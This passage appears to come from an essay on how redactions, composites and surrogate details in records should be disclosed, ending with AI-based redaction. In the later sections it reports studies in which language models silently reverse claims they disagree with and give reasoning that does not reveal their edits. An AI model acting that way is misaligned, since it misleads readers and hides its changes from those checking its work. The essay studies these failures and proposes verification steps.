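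Markham acknowledges that composites can hide variation and make people look too tidy. They can also create a connection that isn't in the data. Suppose five bloggers wrote about self-harm and five others about their parents' divorce. A composite blogger who writes about both would suggest that the two go together, although no real blogger mentioned both.

One of her tests for a fictional account is whether it seems true to people who know the setting. This gives readers little protection, since a false account can be plausible. Her own example shows that an accurate account can also fail the test. She didn't believe a dialogue that a researcher performed at a conference, because the speakers came from Wyoming and the researcher gave them southern accents. The wrong accents hardly show whether the researcher reported the words accurately.

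Her advice on transparency is better. Researchers should explain how they got from their raw material to the finished account, and give examples of how they reworked data without losing fidelity. But she doesn't ask them to mark the invented passages. One of her own studies mixed fictional scenes with exact interview transcripts, and readers need to know which is which. For the blog study, a sentence saying that the researchers had composed the posts from several real ones would have told readers much of what they needed to know. The publisher knew the posts were composites and still refused to publish, which seems too strict if the article would have told readers too.

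Markham has been wary of handing the job to software. The title of her 2023 masterclass ends with "why ChatGPT is not currently the best solution" (listed in Markham (2023), in *Fabrication as Ethical Practice*). Today's models would write a far more convincing blog post, but it could still misrepresent the bloggers.

News organizations have generally been stricter than Markham. The Associated Press has long banned pseudonyms, composite characters, and fictional ages, places and dates. Its reporters can leave out a source's name but can't make one up. A ban like this spares readers from working out which details are real, but it would have prevented a reporter from using the bloggers' material as Markham's colleagues did.

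### What each rule discloses

The table compares what the rules require, or in the case of the UK Data Service and Markham, what they recommend.

| Rule | That editing occurred | Where | What kind | Why | Whether meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA, requested records | Yes | If technically feasible | Deletion and its amount | Exemption | No |
| FOIA, published opinions and manuals | Yes | If technically feasible | Deletion and its extent | Written explanation | No |
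| *Vaughn* index | Yes | By document or portion | Description of the withheld material | Detailed justification | No |
| Rule 106 | If the other party objects | Yes, by adding the missing words | Omission | No | Indirectly, through the judge's ruling |
| Brackets and ellipses | Yes | Yes | Cut, insertion or change | No | No |
| ICMJE | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, by an assurance that it did not |
| UK Data Service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional | No |
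| Markham | Yes | No | In general terms | In general terms | Partly, through examples |

The last column is nearly empty for understandable reasons. An agency that labeled a deletion "this changes the meaning of the paragraph" would reveal part of what it had withheld. It is also much easier to check that an editor put a bracket in the right place than to check a statement about meaning.

No single rule in the table covers every column. An interview archive that followed the UK Data Service's advice and also gave the ICMJE's assurance would cover all of them except "why", which it could add in a sentence.

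### How readers respond to an explanation

These rules are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from the marks. The experiments by Nyhan and colleagues on the crash of TWA Flight 800 provide some evidence on whether they do. The follow-up had 2,515 new participants, and those who saw the black redaction boxes read a note beforehand giving the security reasons for them. The table gives the average belief in a conspiracy, on a scale from 1 to 6, in both experiments.

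| What participants read | First experiment, no explanation | Follow-up, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 2.50 |

The boxes raised the average by 0.20 points without an explanatory note and by 0.15 with one. That difference is too small to show that the note helped. In the follow-up, people who read the documents with boxes were significantly less inclined to believe in a conspiracy than people who read the recipes, which hadn't been true in the first experiment. The note may not be the reason for this change, because the two experiments took place more than a year apart and nobody was randomly assigned to see the boxes with or without it.

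In the first experiment, the boxes had a clear effect on people who scored low on a measure of conspiratorial thinking, so conspiracy-minded readers don't account for the result. The researchers had predicted a larger effect among people who scored high, but it was not significantly larger.

The note explained all the redactions at once. Nyhan and colleagues didn't test a label beside each redaction or a notice that names and ages were invented. They measured beliefs about the crash, not about what the documents said. They suggest that other researchers vary the number of redactions, their position and the reason given. Their results show that a general explanation can leave suspicion largely intact, but not that more specific marks would also fail.

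### When a mark reveals what it hides

A mark can also tell readers too much. In *Gray v. Maryland*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that jurors who saw the word "deleted" would realize it stood for the defendant in front of them. The Court considered the problem again in 2023, when it reviewed the murder trial of Adam Samia and Carl Stillwell. Stillwell had confessed and implicated Samia, and the trial judge had the confession altered to refer to an "other person". According to SCOTUSblog's *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Court held six to three that this did not violate Samia's rights, because the altered confession did not directly accuse him and the judge had told the jury to use it only against Stillwell.

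The majority distinguished *Gray* on the ground that the new redaction wasn't obvious. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that there was not "a lick of difference" between the two confessions, given the other evidence at the trial. She may well be right that the jurors could work out who the other person was. But Samia was in fact another person, so a juror who didn't notice the edit would believe nothing false about the crime. Leaving out a conspicuous mark is therefore safer when the replacement is a broader term that is true in its sentence than when it is invented.

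Even the size of a mark can reveal what it covers. If the suspects in a case are called Li and Montgomery, a very short black bar probably covers "Li". An agency can avoid this by using a label of fixed length, such as "[name]", which still shows that it deleted one name.

The conflict is hardest to avoid with surrogates. Suppose a hospital follows the UK Data Service's advice and brackets every replacement, but its software misses a name:

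> [Mr Keller] came to the clinic with his daughter Priya.

Because the brackets mark "Keller" as invented, a reader can infer that "Priya" is real. Without them, the reader could not easily tell the missed name from the false ones. Marking each surrogate therefore protects the reader from a false belief but exposes the people whose names the software missed.

The UK Data Service can reasonably recommend brackets because it also tells researchers to review the output of any automated tool carefully. A team with 40 interviews can read them all and is likely to find a real name the tool missed, such as "Priya". A hospital releasing a million notes can't read them all, so some real names will almost certainly remain. If the replacements are in brackets, readers can tell that any name without brackets is real.

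This is a reason not to bracket names, but it applies less to the rest of the note. If an editor replaces "Parkinson's disease" with "[a neurological disease]", the brackets don't help anyone find a missed surname, though they do suggest that the disease was distinctive enough to be worth hiding. That could matter if only one patient in the town has it.

### Four remedies

There are several ways to tell people about surrogates without marking each one. The surrogate version of the clinic letter is a useful test of them because it contains two kinds of false statement. The editor meant to change the patient's age from 34 to 37, but the change from "Parkinson's disease" to "Marsh's disease" was a mistake that nobody noticed.

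| Remedy | Belief that the patient is 37 | Belief in "Marsh's disease" |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for the whole dataset | The reader may doubt it | The reader will probably keep it |
| List of altered fields | Repaired | Not repaired, and perhaps strengthened |
| Sealed log for auditors | Not repaired | Repaired only if an auditor finds the error and someone publishes a correction |
| Controlled access to the source | Repaired for approved readers who check | Repaired for approved readers who check |

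A notice for the whole dataset, such as "Some details differ from the original records", doesn't expose missed names, but it is too vague to be much use. A cautious researcher might distrust every dose, and a hurried one might ignore the notice.

**A list of altered fields** is the only one of the four that reliably corrects an ordinary reader's false belief, if it appears where she will see it. If the letter comes with the statement "Names, ages and workplaces are invented", she stops believing that the patient is 37, and any real name the software missed still doesn't stand out. The hospital should avoid saying "All names are invented", which is untrue if the software missed one. "Software replaced the names it found" is accurate and still doesn't reveal which name is real.

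However, a list covers only the changes the editor intended. Because the list doesn't mention diagnoses, a reader may trust "Marsh's disease" more than she would have without the list. The same applies to a missing "not" or a dropped allergy. A hospital that publishes such a list implicitly vouches for everything not on it, so the hospital needs some evidence that the software left those details unchanged.

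**A sealed log** can provide that evidence. An auditor who saw "Parkinson's" and "Marsh's" side by side would recognize the mistake. But readers of the letter would keep believing in Marsh's disease until someone corrected the public copy, and they would learn nothing about the ordinary surrogates. The log is also as sensitive as the source, because it pairs each false name with the real one. The ICMJE accepts a similar arrangement for consent forms. A journal can let the author keep the signed form and give the journal a written statement that it exists, so the journal never learns who the patient is. An auditor could likewise publish an error rate without publishing the log.

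**Controlled access** lets some people check the source. Slides from the UK Data Service (2023) describe data that authorized users can consult remotely or in a safe room, after training and with a research proposal. The archive recommends regulating access where anonymization would remove too much of the content. This is the best of the four for a researcher whose conclusions depend on an exact age or diagnosis, because she can see the true value rather than just a warning that the one shown is false.

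Letting selected people see the original does little for anybody else. Members of Congress could read unredacted versions of the released Epstein files, but the public still had only the redacted versions and whatever the members chose to say about them. If a hospital let approved researchers see the original clinic letter and posted the surrogate version online, a patient who read the posted version could still spend an evening searching for information about Marsh's disease.

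## What an AI system should disclose about its edits

A list of altered fields is useful only if it's complete, so whoever writes it has to know everything that changed. A clerk who covers names with a black pen knows that she left everything else alone. But a language model that regenerates a whole note can change words nobody asked it to touch, so a hospital that runs a million notes through one can't assume the rest of the text is unchanged. The hospital can ask the model what it changed, but the answer may be wrong.

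### Changes nobody asked for

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. They paired each editing instruction with one that should undo it. In one pair, the model split a nonprofit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merged them in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. The researchers ran ten pairs in a row on each set of documents and scored how much of the original content survived.

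| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Newer models have replaced all four. The first column is the most relevant to redaction, since a hospital usually edits a note once, not 20 times. If the two edits did equal damage, Gemini lost about 1.6% of the content in each. Removing names should be easier than reorganizing a ledger, but 1.6% of a 500-word note is eight words, and losing a single "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

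Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse than they had without the tools, by about 6 points on average. The models could have used the tools to make targeted changes, but they more often wrote out files than ran code. The researchers describe their setup as basic, and a better one might produce better results.

Similar problems occur in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs by five leading models that fixed the fault but changed far more code than necessary. In 63%, the model had solved the task again from scratch instead of patching the existing code, and in 35% it had changed what the program returned or did. The researchers chose these repairs because they were excessive, so the figures don't measure how common excessive edits are. In a separate test of Qwen models, an instruction to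 preserve the existing code consistently reduced the excess, but using a larger model did not.

### Changes to claims the model rejects

Some unrequested changes depend on what the document claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short reports. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. They asked 22 models and training versions of models to summarize the reports. A summary counted as faithful if it gave the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

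Every model was less faithful to the reports it disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6's faithfulness rate fell from 99% to 67%. The most worrying failure was a silent reversal, in which the summary stated the opposite of the report without warning. On safety-related topics, the open model Tulu-3 70B did this in 6% of cases after an early stage of training and in 47% after a later stage that taught it to prefer some answers over others.

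The study counts refusals as unfaithful, so its overall rates overstate how often readers would be misled. Claude refused to summarize 47% of the safety-related reports and reversed only 1.3% without saying so.

These rates come from summaries and may not apply to redactions, but editing a record still carries a clear risk. If a patient told a nurse that a vaccine caused her seizures, a model removing her name might also "correct" the claim and misrepresent what she said.

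### Whether models describe their edits accurately

There is little direct evidence on what AI systems should disclose about their edits. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before summarizing. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning was usually about structure or style, with no mention of whether the claim was true. Someone reading that reasoning as a record of the edits would have found nothing wrong. Asking for reasoning also made some models less faithful. Llama-3.1-70B faithfully reported 70% of the claims it disagreed with when it wasn't asked for reasoning, and 54% when it was.

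*Editing with AI* (2025) studied doctors who used a model to revise answers to patients' questions. It found five cases in which the model did not carry out an instruction as the doctor intended. Highlighting the model's changes helped the doctors catch these errors quickly.

Researchers could easily test whether a model reports its edits accurately. They could have it redact 1,000 notes and list its changes, use an ordinary comparison program to find the actual changes, and count both the changes missing from the model's list and the listed changes it never made. Until somebody reports good results from such a test, a hospital should check a model's account of its own edits.

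### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For instance, someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

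This is sensible guidance for redaction too. It implies Claude should remove the names, leave the other words alone and mention any other problem it notices. But the reader of a redacted record, unlike an essay's author, usually can't see both versions and object to a bad edit.

The constitution's rule on honesty less clearly covers a researcher who opens the note a month later. A commentary on *Claude's Constitution* (2026) quotes it as saying that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". The commentary objects that "lie" and "deceive" imply intent and knowledge of the truth. A model that drops a "not" by accident has arguably done neither. The researcher is also not obviously someone Claude is "interacting with".

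Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should still consider other people's interests. For example, in a negotiation it should be honest with the other side, even though it doesn't represent them. The reader of a redacted record is in a similar position, except that she never joins the conversation. Extending the same honesty to her would be reasonable, but the example doesn't settle whether Claude should.

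*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or a character. An invented surname may be one, and so arguably not a lie, when Claude gives it to the hospital that asked for it, because the hospital knows it is false. This argument doesn't apply to a recipient who wasn't told the name was invented.

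OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. A redaction rule in either document could be short. For example, the model should change only what the request covers, and should tell the requester about any other change and about any requested change that hides or reverses a finding.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

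Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, which has passed. According to the law firm Cobalt, content already in circulation before August 2 does not need a mark.

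The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), an alteration is substantial if it significantly changes the input or its meaning, which must be assessed case by case. The exemption can apply to part of a system's work, so a general chatbot's minor corrections do not need marking even though its essays do.

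The examples in the guidelines follow the difference between hiding a detail and inventing one fairly closely. Blurring a face is exempt from marking, but a mark is required for replacing a face, for AI-written summaries, and for rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text. Neither list includes redacting text. By analogy, a tool that puts black bars over names is probably exempt, and one that rewrites a complaint is probably not. Surrogates are harder to classify, because a false surname may leave the meaning of a medical note intact while a false age changes it.

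The European Commission's guidelines on AI transparency are not binding, although the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape enforcement. When the Commission approved the text in July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

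The exemption is least helpful when an edit goes wrong. Suppose a provider relies on it for a tool designed only to remove names. If the tool deletes the "not" from "The scan did not show a tumor", it substantially changes the meaning, but the provider won't know that the note needs a mark.

Even a marked note would show the reader only that an AI system generated or manipulated the text, not which words it changed. The European Commission says that providers don't have to keep a full history of modifications.

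Article 50(4) separately requires organizations to disclose AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that published a softened inspection report after a quick human review might therefore not have to disclose anything under this rule.

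### Which AI materials US agencies must keep

A log might let an auditor find an edit that nobody disclosed to readers. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on August 21, 2026, explains which AI materials federal agencies must preserve. Using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or log is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff relied on it in a decision, shared it, or need it to meet a legal obligation.

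The guidance discusses audit trails, which log a user's prompts and results. A trail is probably not a record if an employee keeps it only to refresh her memory or if it stays only in the AI system. It becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

The examples do not include redaction logs, and the closest one concerns searches. An agency may require its freedom-of-information staff to keep the prompts they used to search for records, because it may later have to describe the search in a declaration to a court. The same reasoning applies to redaction, since agencies also have to defend their deletions in court. A log that staff relied on when deciding what to withhold is therefore probably a record.

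It is less certain how long the agency must keep the redaction log. The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency could argue that a redaction log is intermediary and delete it once the redacted copy is ready, before any requester can challenge the copy. The better reading is that a possible lawsuit gives the agency a legal need for the log, but an explicit rule would be safer.

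### Three requests

What an AI system "owes" people is shorthand for how its developers and operators should make it behave. Take an invented complaint that a company's manager gives to an AI system:

> Daniel Price put his hand on my thigh and said I would lose my shifts if I reported him. Maria Lopes saw it.

If the manager's instruction is "Remove the names," the system should replace the names in the complaint with "[PERSON 1]" and "[PERSON 2]" and leave every other word unchanged. This withholds Price's and Lopes's names, as the manager asked, and keeps the woman's allegation in her own words. The labels also show the eventual reader that the accused and the witness are different people. The system should tell the manager that colleagues might still recognize the people involved.

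The system can reasonably leave any further disclosure to the manager here. She knows what she asked for, the labels are visible, and adding a notice to the document would itself be an unrequested edit.

**"Anonymize this for the board, so it doesn't say what he did."** The manager has asked the system to hide both the people and the allegation. The system should tell her that it can hide the people without hiding the allegation, instead of just writing "An employee raised a concern about a colleague". It could offer "The complaint alleges unwanted touching and a threat about work", or keep the labeled names and replace the first sentence with "[allegation withheld]".

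The manager may have a good reason that the system can't see. The board might want only a count of complaints, or a lawyer might have advised her to withhold details during an investigation. Anthropic wants Claude to give businesses the benefit of the doubt about unexplained instructions, but less of it as the potential for harm rises. Such reasons could justify withholding the allegation, but they don't justify presenting the rest as the anonymized complaint. The board should be able to tell that the allegation was left out. Otherwise it may decide that the matter is trivial, and the woman who complained, who has the most to lose from that mistake, would have no chance to correct it.

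Suppose a hospital wants outside advice on a 75-year-old woman whose new headache suggests giant cell arteritis, and it asks an AI system to replace her name, age and job without telling the specialist. If the system changes her age to 25, the specialist will probably dismiss that diagnosis, and she could go blind. The system should refuse to invent an age, offer "in her seventies" instead, and give the hospital a list of what it replaced. An invented name and job are less risky, but the specialist should still know they were invented, because some jobs expose people to chemicals that cause headaches.

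The hospital could reply that it is responsible for the patient, that it has a contract with the specialist, and that the system has no information about the contract's terms. If the contract states that names and jobs are invented, the system need not repeat this in every letter. The false age is different because the specialist needs the true age to give good advice. A plausible false detail also gives the recipient no reason to question it, as with the cover stories that AI agents can invent for their users.

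Disclosing requested edits is therefore mostly the responsibility of the person who asked for them, except where the system can see that silence could seriously harm someone. But she can't disclose edits she doesn't know about, so the system first has to give her a full report. A manager, for example, can't warn the board about a missing "not" if the system never told her about it.

### A procedure that someone can check

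The report is more trustworthy if it doesn't depend on the model's own account. A hospital or agency could arrange this in four steps:

1. **Limit the edits.** The model marks the spans to change and proposes replacements. Ordinary software inserts them and copies everything else from the source.
2. **Compare the versions.** A separate program lists every difference between the source and the edited text, and rejects the text if any difference lies outside a marked span.
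3. **Flag risky changes.** Software picks out changes that may affect meaning, such as those involving a dose, a date, a diagnosis, a negation or a whole deleted sentence.
4. **Send these to a person.** The reviewer sees both versions side by side, corrects mistakes and approves the notice to readers.

The comparison would find four changes in the surrogate version of the clinic letter: the doctor's name, the age, the hospital and "Parkinson's disease". All four are inside marked spans, so the text would pass the second step. The third step should flag the new "Marsh's disease" for the reviewer, because the change affects a diagnosis and the sentence contains a "not".

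The second step needs an exact comparison, not a similarity score. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including ratings by GPT 5.4, explained at most a quarter of the variation in their own detailed scores.

The main drawback is the time people spend on review. If the software flags 5% of a million notes and each takes 30 seconds to check, that is about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. The hospital also has to protect the list of differences, which contains the real names. The procedure gives up some privacy too, because removing clues spread across a whole passage may require free rewriting. A person would have to compare any rewritten passage with its source in full.

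The procedure would still miss some errors. It can't detect a name that the model failed to mark, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever the software suggests. Limiting edits to chosen spans doesn't make the edits correct. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026), which describes a system that repairs selected parts of a summary, warns that the system may miss unsupported claims or introduce new errors. In the British side-effect reports, a model that only masked words still hid some clinically relevant information.

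The flags also depend on someone guessing in advance which details matter. Software that flags changes to doses and diagnoses would let a changed town name through without review, even if researchers later used the notes to map a disease.
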